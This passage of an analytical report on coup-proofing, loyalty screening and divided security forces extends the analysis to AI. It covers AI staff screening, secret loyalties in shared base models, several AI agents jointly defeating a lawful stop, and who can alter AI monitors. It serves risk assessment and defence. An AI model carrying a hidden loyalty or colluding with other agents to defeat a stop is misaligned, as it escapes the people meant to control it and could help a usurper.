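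This supports the idea that people with poor prospects make willing enforcers, but it doesn't show that the generals preferred them for their loyalty. Scharpf and Gläßel point out that superiors can observe competence but not loyalty, and researchers testing the theory have the same difficulty. McMahon and Slantchev, by contrast, argue that a ruler always gains from skilled guards and should limit their resources rather than their skill.

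The Argentine army was also largely merit-based, but fair grading did not keep it from supplying officers to a secret police. Fair grading may even have helped, by steadily producing officers who had no other way to advance. Scharpf sees the same career pressure in companies and in ICE and the FBI, where he says staff cuts and new recruitment schemes create it (University of Copenhagen, 2026). He and Gläßel apply the argument to American law enforcement at greater length in *The Secret Police Playbook*. These extensions are plausible, but the Argentine data cannot confirm them.

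### What loyalty costs in battle

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares the armies of North and South Vietnam, and those of Iraq and Iran, by how they promoted officers, trained troops, arranged command and shared information. Armies that did these things in ways meant to prevent coups usually fought badly, even when well equipped. In South Vietnam, one division whose commanders worked under different practices fought much better than most others.

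Iraq's performance improved within a single war. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, the danger of losing pushed Saddam to trust abler officers, at least for a time. He allowed parts of his army to promote on merit, train harder and make more of their own decisions. In April 1988 they retook Faw in less than two days, though chemical weapons and American intelligence contributed to the victory along with better organization.

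Some rulers don't adjust like this. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the immediate threat but gives the dictator more to lose. He therefore values loyalty over competence, and better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop a disastrous decision.

### China's military purges

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has removed much of his high command since 2023. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest count, using a database built for CSIS, a Washington think tank. It lists 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged from 2022 to February 2026, and 65 more who went missing or may have been purged. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or became one later, 41 are in one of these two groups. Fravel, in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges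 of China's Military*, estimates that the purges affected about 52 percent of roughly 176 leadership posts. An officer who goes missing hasn't necessarily been purged, and one missing theatre commander later reappeared.

Personal ties gave little protection. General Zhang Youxia, the son of a close friend of Xi's father, had long seemed to be Xi's closest military ally. In September 2026 China announced his removal and that of General Liu Zhenli for disloyalty and corruption. *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the charges included the unprecedented one of forming cliques and factions. A party meeting in October confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, including both men, according to *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026). *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) notes that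 only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, were still filled.

The official explanation for the purges is corruption and damage to the party's control of the army. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official who heads a Chinese think tank, told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers makes the forces more effective, and he rejected the view that Xi was concentrating personal power (*China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). Corruption in weapons buying was serious enough to explain some of the dismissals, but Lin and colleagues think it doesn't explain them all and that politics played a key part.

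The damage to the army is visible mainly in complex operations. In 2024, China began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of an event it objected to. In 2025, it took 19 days in one case and 12 in another. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to 6. But overall military activity rose in 2025, and a few delayed exercises are weak evidence of how the army would perform in a war. With Zhang's removal, China also lost its most senior officer with combat experience, which he had gained fighting Vietnam in 1979.

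Xi's promotions show how hard it is to select for loyalty. He promoted 35 officers to the top rank from 2020 onwards, and by early 2026 the authorities had purged, or possibly purged, 29 of them. Either his screening failed to find reliable people, they became less reliable once they had power, or he came to distrust them without good reason. A leader who can examine candidates for decades and still misjudge most of them would want a better test of loyalty.

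### Screening staff with AI

Language models greatly reduce the labor needed to screen people. Saddam needed thousands of people to watch his armed forces, but a small office with access to an organization's servers could have a model read every personnel file and message. Two reported cases suggest how this might start, though neither is well documented.

The first concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in the Trump administration. In April 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that DOGE was using AI to scan federal workers' communications for hostility to the president (recounted in Fortune's *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment*, 2025). Reuters also reported that Trump appointees had told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the monitoring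 would look for language hostile to Trump or Musk (text in KSL's *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*).

The EPA replied that it was looking at AI to improve its efficiency, but that it was not using AI in the personnel decisions it made with DOGE. This left open whether AI was monitoring employees for disloyalty, as Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly using AI to monitor government comms* notes. Silicon UK reports that the White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to requests for comment. The evidence is reasonably good that managers heard about such monitoring and weaker that it took place. It does not show whether anyone lost a job because of it.

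OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. When a news article about internal matters appears, the security team gives the text to this system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It identifies files or channels containing the information and shows who had access to them. This account comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relies on a single source quoted by another publication, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but the same search would also find an employee who had told a journalist about a leader's misconduct.

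An AI screening tool can make it easier for a leader to get unlawful orders carried out, even if the tool makes many mistakes. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 1,000 would refuse an unlawful order, and the leader needs 20 employees, chosen at random, to carry it out. Without screening, the chance that none of the 20 would refuse is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. Now suppose the leader first dismisses everyone the tool flags, including 10 percent of those who would obey. The table shows the results when the tool detects most of the employees who would refuse, and when those employees have learned to hide their views.

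| Screening | People dismissed | Refusers left | Chance that none of 20 would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 12% |
| Detects 80% of refusers | 1,700 | 200 of 8,300 | 61% |
| Detects 20% of refusers | 1,100 | 800 of 8,900 | 15% |

In the second row, more than half of the people dismissed would have obeyed. An employer who wanted a fair process could not accept that error rate, but a leader who could replace them with AI might.

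The last row gives the main argument against this kind of screening. A model can't observe loyalty directly, so it relies on proxies such as word choice, attendance or friendships, and people change these once they know they are being judged on them. An EPA manager reportedly told staff to be careful about what they said, typed and did. In November 2026, Chinese army lecturers explained the party's latest decisions in 37 lectures and 41 discussion sessions that reached more than 101,000 people, Lianhe Zaobao reports, but listening to a lecture doesn't show loyalty, because disloyal people can do it just as easily. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls such pretence "preference falsification" and argues that it can leave rulers unaware of how little support they have.

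Hiding objections is only a partial defence. A person who hides every objection may still refuse when the order comes, but will have trouble finding others who would do the same. A tool that compares messages with years of older records may also find opinions that people expressed before they knew anyone was looking.

### Able workers without ambitions

AI can also change the trade-off, first by making loyal people more capable. In the adviser example, the able candidate was worth 150 and the mediocre one 100. If an AI assistant raised the mediocre adviser's value to 140, the ruler would prefer the able one only when the chance of a plot was below one in six, rather than below five in six. A leader could then fill far more posts with old friends before the organization's work suffered.

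An AI worker that did the whole job and could not be bribed would end the trade-off, giving the ruler the full 150 with no risk from the adviser. It would also remove the pressure that made Saddam trust more capable officers in 1986. Zakharov (2018) argues in *Resource curse in autocracies* that promoting a competent person can help entrench an autocrat in human administrations too, because the autocrat can use the added efficiency to gain more security without giving up much economic growth. Better administration is therefore not a safeguard unless the leader is also accountable.

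The trade-off would return if the AI had a secret loyalty to someone else. A very capable model, like the able vizier, would then be good at judging when a betrayal would succeed. Its owner would also find it easier to measure how well the model works than whom it would serve in a crisis, an asymmetry that Scharpf and Gläßel describe among officers. Unlike a ruler choosing a general, though, developers can test copies of a model thousands of times before relying on it.

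### Signs to look for and checks that help

An assessor should begin with the posts held by the smallest group that could carry out each dangerous act, and with the lawyers, auditors and security staff who could expose it. A leader can fill these few posts with loyalists while the rest of the organization hires normally, so averages for the whole staff may hide the problem. Each sign in the table has innocent explanations that the assessor should rule out first.

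| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's friends, relatives or former staff hold most of the key posts | The organization is young and its founders knew one another | An outside body confirms appointments to these posts |
| Promotions pass over better-rated candidates | The ratings miss a skill the post needs | Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal |
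| Acting appointees hold key posts for months | Recruitment is slow | A time limit, after which the outside body fills the post |
| People who object tend to lose their posts | They performed badly or broke rules | Removal only for a stated cause, decided by people the leader did not choose |
| The leader's office can search staff messages or score attitudes | It is investigating a leak | Independent approval for each search and a ban on loyalty scores |

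Comparing departure rates helps with the fourth sign. If 6 of the 20 people who formally objected to a decision left within a year, compared with 50 of the other 1,000 employees, the objectors left at six times the rate of other employees. The assessor still has to read the files, because with so few cases, two or three ordinary resignations could account for much of the difference.

Merit rules make it harder to fill posts with loyalists, but Argentina shows that they aren't enough. People whose careers have stalled will be easy to recruit for work that others refuse unless they have a respectable way out, such as a pension or a transfer. The assessor should also check who sets the merit criteria, because a leader who can define merit as commitment to their own mission can openly screen for loyalty.

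Protected tenure is best limited to a small number of posts. If it covered everyone, it would shield corrupt and incompetent people and give a leader a good argument for abolishing it. It must also protect against quiet forms of removal, such as transferring an auditor to an unimportant post or cutting off her access to computer systems. Where a leader has already stacked an organization with loyalists, Harkness's findings support replacing them gradually and giving them retirement income, especially if they are armed.

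Outside confirmation fails if the leader can avoid it by making temporary appointments. By Lin and colleagues' count, only 11 of 52 key Chinese military posts had permanent holders in early 2026, and acting officers filled another 23. In August many senior posts still appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Turmoil explains much of this, but an acting officer who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to please whoever awards it.

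Zakharov's model suggests a further protection. Officials who can easily find other work are less reliable to a dictator, but they can help protect a constitution because they are freer to refuse orders. An engineer who would lose unvested shares or the right to live in the country by leaving is much less free to refuse. Companies can reduce this dependence by letting people in key posts keep their shares if they leave after a formal objection. Such a departure should also trigger a report to the board or the regulator, because otherwise the leader can appoint someone more obedient before anyone outside hears of it.

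## Check whether divided forces restrain the leader or only the leader's rivals

A leader who can't find enough reliable people can still divide the unreliable ones, so that anyone who turns against the leader meets opposition. Rulers do this by counterbalancing their armies with rival forces, and governments may soon do something similar by buying AI from several suppliers. Either arrangement can look like a system of checks even if every part takes orders from the same person, so an assessor has to find out whether it would restrain the leader or only the leader's rivals.

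### How counterbalancing is supposed to work

The political scientist Erica De Bruin, like Quinlivan, counts only forces that report to the ruler outside the military chain of command and have access to the centres of power, as she explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*. A presidential guard or militarized police force can meet both conditions, but a distant border garrison meets neither.

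Divided forces could protect a ruler by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Officers in a single army meet all the time, so plotters can sound one another out without attracting attention. Commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters may have to announce a coup in public and hope that the other forces accept it.

The other proposed mechanism is that separate forces have stronger reasons to resist a coup. Over time, a guard or militia develops interests of its own, such as its budget and status. New rulers may see it as a threat and disband it, so its members may fight for the old ruler even if they don't much like him. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, calls this a commitment problem, because plotters can't credibly promise to leave the rival force alone once they hold power.

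### Fewer successful coups, but not fewer attempts

De Bruin (2018) tested both mechanisms in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using statistics and sixteen case studies. Her data cover 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She compiled them from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories, and *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes the data in full. Unlike many earlier researchers, she examined rulers who fell as well as those who survived.

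Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had divided their forces. Twelve of the sixteen attempts in the case studies failed, and resistance by rival forces explained the outcomes much better than coordination problems did. In one of the cases, Kenya's Daniel arap Moi survived a bloody attempt by part of the air force in 1982.

But countries with divided forces did not have fewer coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin attributes this to resentment among soldiers who see a rival force gaining money and status at their expense. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard, and the army overthrew him in 1966. Modibo Keita of Mali created a popular militia and was overthrown in 1968. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba relied on paramilitary police and stayed in power.

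The type of force may therefore matter. De Bruin found that, across all the countries she studied, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. Creating a presidential guard may still be risky, as Nkrumah's fall suggests, and dividing the data by type of force leaves fewer cases to judge from.

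Coup attempts were also more likely to grow into civil wars when an armed rival to the military existed. De Bruin contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to a civil war. A rival force that resists a coup can save the ruler, but it can also start a war, because each side has troops and a reason to fight.

### Why other studies disagree

Researchers have studied the same question with different data and reached different answers.

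| Study | How it measures division | Effect on attempts | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Forces outside army command that can reach the capital | No fewer, and more in the year after a new force appears | Fewer succeed |
| Powell's dissertation | Number of ground forces, size of paramilitary forces, and an older combined measure | No clear effect | Fewer succeed |
| Powell's article | Number of ground forces, and paramilitary forces | Fewer with paramilitary forces | Fewer succeed with paramilitary forces |
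| Böhmelt and Pilster | Number of rival ground forces, weighted by size | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No clear effect |
| Jin | Sixteen signs of coup-proofing combined | Fewer | Fewer, but not after allowing for wealth and democracy |

Two of these results come from Powell's work in 2012. His doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict*, found that having more ground forces lowered the estimated chance that a coup would succeed from 77 to 22 percent but did not clearly prevent attempts. His article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* concluded that counterbalancing does deter coup activity. According to Hwalmin Jin's *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* (2024), the article found a significant effect from paramilitary forces but not from the number of ground forces.

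Part of the trouble is deciding what to count. An influential early measure by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer combined the number of rival forces with the number of people in them. Its data run only from 1966 to 1986, and Powell reports that 75 percent of the values are interpolated, or estimated from neighbouring years. When he used the measure, he lost 49 countries and more than 71 percent of his observations. Many researchers also relied on *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey whose early editions left out countries with fewer than 5,000 soldiers, many of them in Africa. The data are therefore thinnest for some of the countries where a small force could decide a coup.

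Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, offer a different explanation. They argue that dividing forces protects a ruler only up to a point, after which the risk of a coup may rise again. Their data for 1975 to 1999 support this U-shaped pattern for coup attempts, which were least likely with about two equally strong forces. A study that assumes a steady effect could miss this pattern because the fall and the later rise would partly cancel out.

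Jin combined signs of coup-proofing, such as separate forces, civilian ministers, purges and cuts in military spending, into one index for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. Higher scores were associated with fewer coup attempts. This suggests rulers may do better using several methods together, but a combined index can't show how much of the protection comes from dividing the armed forces.

Rulers who fear a coup also divide their forces more, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Suppose rulers with restless armies face an 8 percent yearly risk of a coup attempt and other rulers face 4 percent. If only the first group divides its forces and this halves its risk, both groups end up at 4 percent, and the division appears useless. If the division lowers the risk only to 6 percent, it appears harmful. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule out this explanation for the coup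 attempts that follow the creation of a new force.

Other evidence suggests that fear does influence these decisions. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster found in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* that countries with a history of coups tend to counterbalance about as much as other countries with such a history. They found no such effect among non-democracies in general.

Even if division works as De Bruin says, a ruler may gain little from it. The chance of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Using Belkin and Schofer's measure, Powell estimates that moving from weakly to strongly divided forces lowers the chance of success from 69 to 36 percent. If attempts became about 1.9 times as likely (0.69/0.36), the ruler would be no safer.

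In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht doubts that these methods remove the underlying danger. He found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became less frequent between 1950 and 2013, but rulers also stayed in office longer, and the risk that a ruler would eventually fall to a coup stayed the same. Plotters tended to strike either just after a change of ruler or after decades of rule, when the incumbent had become a lame duck. Coups were more likely to succeed when the central military leadership supported them. An organization could therefore look stable for years because nobody had yet seen a good opportunity to move against the leader.

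The economist Jerg Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, says his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. Gassebner and colleagues, including Gutmann, tested 66 proposed causes of coups in more than three million versions of a statistical model. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out.

The best-supported finding is that coups more often fail when a ruler has divided the armed forces, although Böhmelt and Pilster did not find this. Researchers have not settled whether division prevents coup attempts. The studies measure protection against coups by insiders, and De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, notes that her book does not cover self-coups, so her results can't show that a president with five rival forces is less able to close parliament than a president with a single force.

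### When the guard leads the coup

A presidential guard is supposed to keep plotters away from the president. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that coups were much more likely to succeed if the plotters captured the leader. Plotters were less likely to capture a leader who had a guard independent of the regular military. But a guard is also dangerous because it is already next to the person plotters need to capture.

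In July 2023, General Tchiani, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, and 350 of his men blockaded President Bazoum's palace. At first it looked like a mutiny, according to *How a mutiny became a(nother) coup* (McCullough and Sandor, 2024). The other security forces could have moved quickly to end it, as the theory of counterbalancing predicts, but their commanders appeared together on national television that night to announce a coup.

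The commanders may have had little reason to defend Bazoum. He had moved to replace two senior generals and reportedly planned to replace Tchiani too, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental democracy organization. The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* argues that the coup did not serve the interests of the armed forces as a whole. If so, the other forces' separate interests were not enough to make them resist. One reason may be that officers join the likely winner, as Singh describes.

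A month later, General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of Gabon's presidential guard, overthrew President Ali Bongo. In 2019, interior ministry troops and the national gendarmerie, a militarized police force, had helped stop a coup attempt led by a lieutenant. Having several forces helped protect Bongo's government against a junior officer, but not against the head of his own guard.

ISS's *Are civil-military relations spurring recent coups in West Africa?*, from a South African research institute, also connects presidential guards with coups or attempted coups in Niger in 2010, Mali in 2012, The Gambia in 2014 and Burkina Faso in 2015. It reports that such guards answer directly to the presidency in French-speaking African countries. ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) reports that the day after the 2023 coup in Niger, the head of Liberia's armed forces,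 Major General Prince C. Johnson III, urged the region's governments to limit the power of their presidential guards.

The cases in which guards rebelled show that separating a guard from the army does not guarantee that the guard will protect the president, or that the army will intervene if the guard turns on him. They don't show how often guards stay loyal. Even Niger's guard stopped a coup attempt in March 2021, days before Bazoum took office.

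### How to count forces of different sizes

A simple count of forces can mislead, because a country with one huge army and two tiny militias has three forces but little balance. Pilster and Böhmelt therefore use the effective number, which political scientists devised to count political parties. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of the total. Its minimum is 1, for a single force, and it equals the actual number of forces only when all are the same size.

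Suppose three forces have 60, 20 and 20 percent of a country's troops. The squared shares are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.44, so the effective number of forces is 1/0.44, or about 2.3. If the two smaller forces share a commander, they count as one force with 40 percent. The sum is then 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the effective number falls to about 1.9.

The calculation also distinguishes between countries that have the same number of forces. Powell points out that Togo and Kenya each had one paramilitary force able to fight on land. Togo's had 750 members, and its army was more than ten times as large, which gives an effective number below 1.2. Kenya's General Service Unit was a quarter the size of the army, which gives about 1.5.

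Troop numbers are still a poor guide to strength. By some accounts, the Kenyan unit could have crushed the army by itself. A small force with armoured vehicles near the presidential palace may matter more than a large one at the border, so an assessor should repeat the calculation counting only the forces that could reach the capital in time.

The effective number also has no fixed safe value. In the example with three forces, a shared commander brings the number closer to two, the value Böhmelt and Pilster associate with the lowest risk of a coup attempt against the ruler. But someone who wants to restrain the ruler would probably prefer separate commanders. And a high number offers little protection if the largest force can seize power before the others respond.

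### Several suppliers of military AI

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, to limit the damage if one provider's systems have a secret loyalty or a serious security flaw. It also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, which limits what any one official can order, no matter who built the systems.

Three suppliers may be less independent than their contracts suggest. Developers often adapt a base model, which is a general-purpose AI model that someone else has trained. A flaw or hidden loyalty in the base model could reach every product built on it. The table gives the effective number for three suppliers with equal shares of the work and for one unequal case.

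| Arrangement | Independent shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Three suppliers with separate base models | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |
| Two of the three build on the same base model | 2/3, 1/3 | 1.8 |
| All three build on the same base model | 1 | 1 |
| Separate base models, but one supplier has most of the work | 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.5 |

The drop from 3 to 1.8 understates the danger of a shared base model. Suppose each base model independently has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden loyalty, and a usurper needs the systems of at least two suppliers. With three separate base models, the chance that at least two are compromised is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. If two suppliers share a base model, a hidden loyalty in that model compromises both, so the chance rises to 1 percent, more than thirty times as high.

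Those odds hold only if no supplier could seize the capital alone. If each of the three could, three separate base models would give a usurper three chances instead of one, and the chance that at least one is compromised would be about 3 percent. Extra suppliers make a government safer only if each has too small a share to act alone or the others can respond in time.

Besides a base model, suppliers may share a cloud company, login software, or a contractor who handles updates. An assessor should calculate the effective number separately for each of these. Even the lowest result is an upper limit on the systems' independence, because one person might control two suppliers through their base model and the third through its cloud company.

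Testing each system separately can also miss dangers from several systems working together. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyses a model of five AI agents by hand and finds combinations that could defeat a lawful stop, although no single agent could. Evaluators therefore need to test the systems together, with the permissions they will have when deployed, and repeat the tests when those permissions change.

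Finding enough suppliers may be difficult. Forethought expects the rising cost of training to reduce the number of leading developers. If one of them gets far ahead, it could become both the military's main supplier and the only organization skilled enough to inspect the systems. A government could keep a weaker supplier in business to avoid depending on one developer, but it would have worse equipment as a result, and commanders would press it to use the best system everywhere during a war.

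AI may also weaken self-interest, which seems to be the main reason that one force in a human army resists another's coup. A guardsman resists partly because he could lose his job, but an AI system has no career to protect. Unless its developers give it aims of its own, one AI system will oppose another only if its instructions require it or someone with authority over it orders it to. The companies that supply the systems do have an interest in resisting, since a usurper might cancel their contracts, but withholding updates may take too long to stop a coup.

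Replacing soldiers with machines could also provoke the kind of resentment De Bruin describes. No study has tested this, but the gradual replacement and retirement income that suit a stacked army might reduce the risk here too.

### Who commands the separate parts

Divided forces protect a leader who commands them all, but they can restrain him if they answer to separate authorities. When Hafez al-Assad's brother threatened him in 1984, Assad could move other units into Damascus because they answered to him. For the same reason, those units would not have restrained Assad himself. Syria had many forces, but their effective number, counted by who could give them orders, was close to 1 whenever their commanders obeyed.

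The early United States tried to restrain its rulers by keeping the national army small and leaving most armed men under other authorities. Within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, the Continental Army had shrunk to 700 men, as Powell recounts, and Congress soon cut it to 80 privates and a few officers. In *Federalist No. 46* (1788), James Madison argued that even if the federal government raised an army of 25,000 or 30,000 men, it would face state militias of nearly half a million.

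Separate authority of this kind does little to restrain a leader who can take it over. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower brought the Guard under federal command and sent in the army to enforce a court order admitting them. A president acting unlawfully could try to use the same power on a force that might oppose him. A separate authority may also break the law itself, as the governor did, so the division works best when a court can decide whose order is valid and both sides expect to obey its ruling.

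The same distinction applies to companies. A chief executive who splits a project among teams that don't know one another's work makes it harder for employees to recognize misconduct or object together. If all the teams report to the executive, the division protects the executive. It could restrain the executive if one team controlled a necessary step, such as releasing computing power for training, and took its instructions from the board.

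An assessor should list every unit, supplier or team that could carry out or block a dangerous act, and find out who can give it orders, cut off its funding or transfer its work to someone else. Units that the same person controls in any of these ways count as one. If a government buys from three suppliers but the president's office can change the instructions of all three systems, an assessor of self-coup risk should count the suppliers as one.

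The assessor should then check whether the separate authority can block the act or only start a fight over it. De Bruin's evidence on civil war is a reason to require two authorities to agree before weapons or computing power become available, rather than give each its own armed force. But joint approval could also let either authority block a lawful response to an attack. A government can limit that risk by requiring joint approval only for acts such as deploying armed systems in its own capital, where a delay is usually less dangerous than an unlawful order.

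## Check who monitors insiders and who monitors the leader

A court or board can block an unlawful act only if it hears about the act in time. Leaders usually know much more about their subordinates than subordinates or outsiders know about leaders. AI could widen this gap, because software can read far more messages than any security service has had the staff to read. It could also narrow the gap, because AI systems can leave detailed records of what they did and who asked them to. An assessor therefore needs to find out who can read which records.

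### Why rulers keep several agencies

A ruler with only one security agency can't check its reports, which helps explain how Nazim Kzar came so close to success in Baghdad in 1973. Suppose an agency has a one in five chance of hiding a plot from the ruler. If three agencies watch the same people and act independently, the chance that all three hide it is 0.2³, or less than 1 percent. But extra agencies also produce more false accusations. If each wrongly accuses 5 percent of loyal officers, about 14 percent of loyal officers (1 − 0.95³) will face at least one false accusation. A ruler who believes every report will purge many people who were never a threat.

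Coup-proofing also harms citizens. Greitens's *Dictators and their Secret Police* argues that rulers face a "coercive dilemma". They need competing agencies that recruit from a narrow, trusted group to prevent coups, but a single coordinated service that recruits widely to prevent popular uprisings, because its agents will know more about the people they watch. Rulers can't fully protect themselves against both threats, so they design their agencies for whichever seems worse when they take power.

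Rulers who fear coups most end up with worse intelligence about the public, because rival agencies have little reason to share what they know and agents from a narrow group have few contacts outside it. The agencies can't easily single out the organizers of a protest, so they hurt many more people, and competition gives them a reason to escalate. Chile had several uncoordinated agencies from 1973 to 1977 and a single lead agency after that. Violence was high in the regime's early years and then fell, as Greitens's theory predicts, although it may also have fallen because the regime had already crushed its opponents.

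Her figures show how much dictatorships differ. Eighteen people a year died under Brazil's military rulers and 1,280 a year under Argentina's. East Germany had one security officer for every 166 people, or one for every 67 counting informants, while Saddam's Iraq had one for every 5,090. The Iraqi figure must leave out some services, because in a country of about 18 million it implies roughly 3,500 officers, fewer than Quinlivan reports in the Military Security Service alone.

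The reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) praise the book but question how stark the choice is. Risa Brooks points out that Egypt's Hosni Mubarak prevented coups for three decades through a bargain with the army, without splitting up his security forces. Some communist states in Eastern Europe relied on close monitoring by the party and on professional officers. Joseph Wright objects that security agencies anticipate a ruler's attempts to constrain them and react. He also notes that nearly all the cases are dictatorships that became democracies peacefully, which most dictatorships have not done. Mehrl and Choulis (2023) find only mixed support in earlier studies for the idea that secret police increase repression.

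Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues (2025) report in *Guardians of the Regime* that less than a third of non-democracies had a secret police between 1950 and 2018. They examined 31 occasions on which an autocracy founded one, using a statistical method that discards factors that add little to a prediction. Protest, foreign rivals and successful coups in neighbouring countries helped predict a new secret police, but coup attempts at home did not. Rulers also needed money and a strong personal hold on power. With so few cases, the method could easily miss a real cause. But if money has been a limit, cheaper monitoring would let more rulers afford a secret police.

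AI might also ease Greitens's dilemma. A ruler could keep the agencies apart and have one AI system combine their files, gaining better intelligence without letting the agencies' chiefs work together. The ruler would then have to trust whoever ran that system.

### How rulers come to depend on their watchers

Security officers who know about every plot can demand a great deal from the ruler they protect. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models two ways the officers might profit from this. In "politics", they use their influence to take a share of what the ruler gains from power. In "corruption", they enrich themselves without reducing the ruler's share, perhaps by taking bribes from traders.

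In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive, and both sides are better off, when the officers can profit only through politics. Opportunities for corruption distort the officers' incentive to prevent threats, so the ruler is better off without them even though someone else pays for the corruption. Smuggling gave the security officials in Quinlivan's account of Syria a reason to protect their positions, but it may also have distracted them from their jobs.

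More money doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) uses another formal model to show that higher security spending can go with a weaker capacity to repress when corruption inside the services is worse. An assessor shouldn't take a large security budget as proof that a leader is well informed.

People would still decide what an AI monitor reads, what it looks for and who receives its alerts, even though the monitor would not take bribes. A technician who could secretly remove one name from the alerts would have some of the power of a corrupt security chief. If only the leader could change these settings, the leader could hide misconduct by allies just as easily. The assessor should list everyone who can alter the monitor and check whether anyone outside the leader's control is notified of any changes.

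### What digital surveillance has changed for citizens

The best statistical evidence comes from China and concerns monitoring of the public. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studies the Golden Shield Project, a police system that linked population databases to identity checks, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. For example, when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

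Xu argues that a government has to spend money on keeping everyone content if it can't tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people. Once it can identify the committed opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on the rest. Counties got the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had completed it with changes in those that had not.

After the first phase, counties with the system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security, depending on the statistical method. In the second phase, counties with the new cameras detained about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties. That nearly doubled the average of 0.13 and amounts to about 66 more known detentions a year across some 660 pilot counties. Spending on welfare and other public goods fell. The detentions are stronger evidence than security spending, which is an uncertain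 measure of repression for the reason Dragu and Gieczewski give. By 2017 counties with the cameras no longer detained more activists than the others. Xu couldn't tell whether the police had already arrested most activists or the activists had learned to hide.

Unrest also leads local governments to buy more surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 incidents of unrest with records of almost 3 million government contracts, according to MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

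Showing that the purchases reduced unrest is harder, because places with more unrest also buy more facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather conditions that make unrest more likely, and found that these conditions had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. They acknowledge that they could not estimate the purchases' effect on unrest directly.

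The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State*, the subject of an interview by Cheung (2024), that China's political control depends less on facial recognition and location tracking than on the people who staff its surveillance system. The fall in police hiring suggests that this may be changing, but it doesn't show that the technology could work without them.

Democracies use similar systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Moscow introduced face payment on its metro as a convenience, and by 2022 the system had led to the detention of 141 people over protests. Israel's army says its analysts verify targets recommended by its Lavender system, but investigative reports describe checks lasting 20 seconds. In Xinjiang, advanced cameras fed a system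 that used simple rules to decide whom to detain. Sania and colleagues conclude that abuse depends less on how advanced a system is than on how people connect, use and supervise it.

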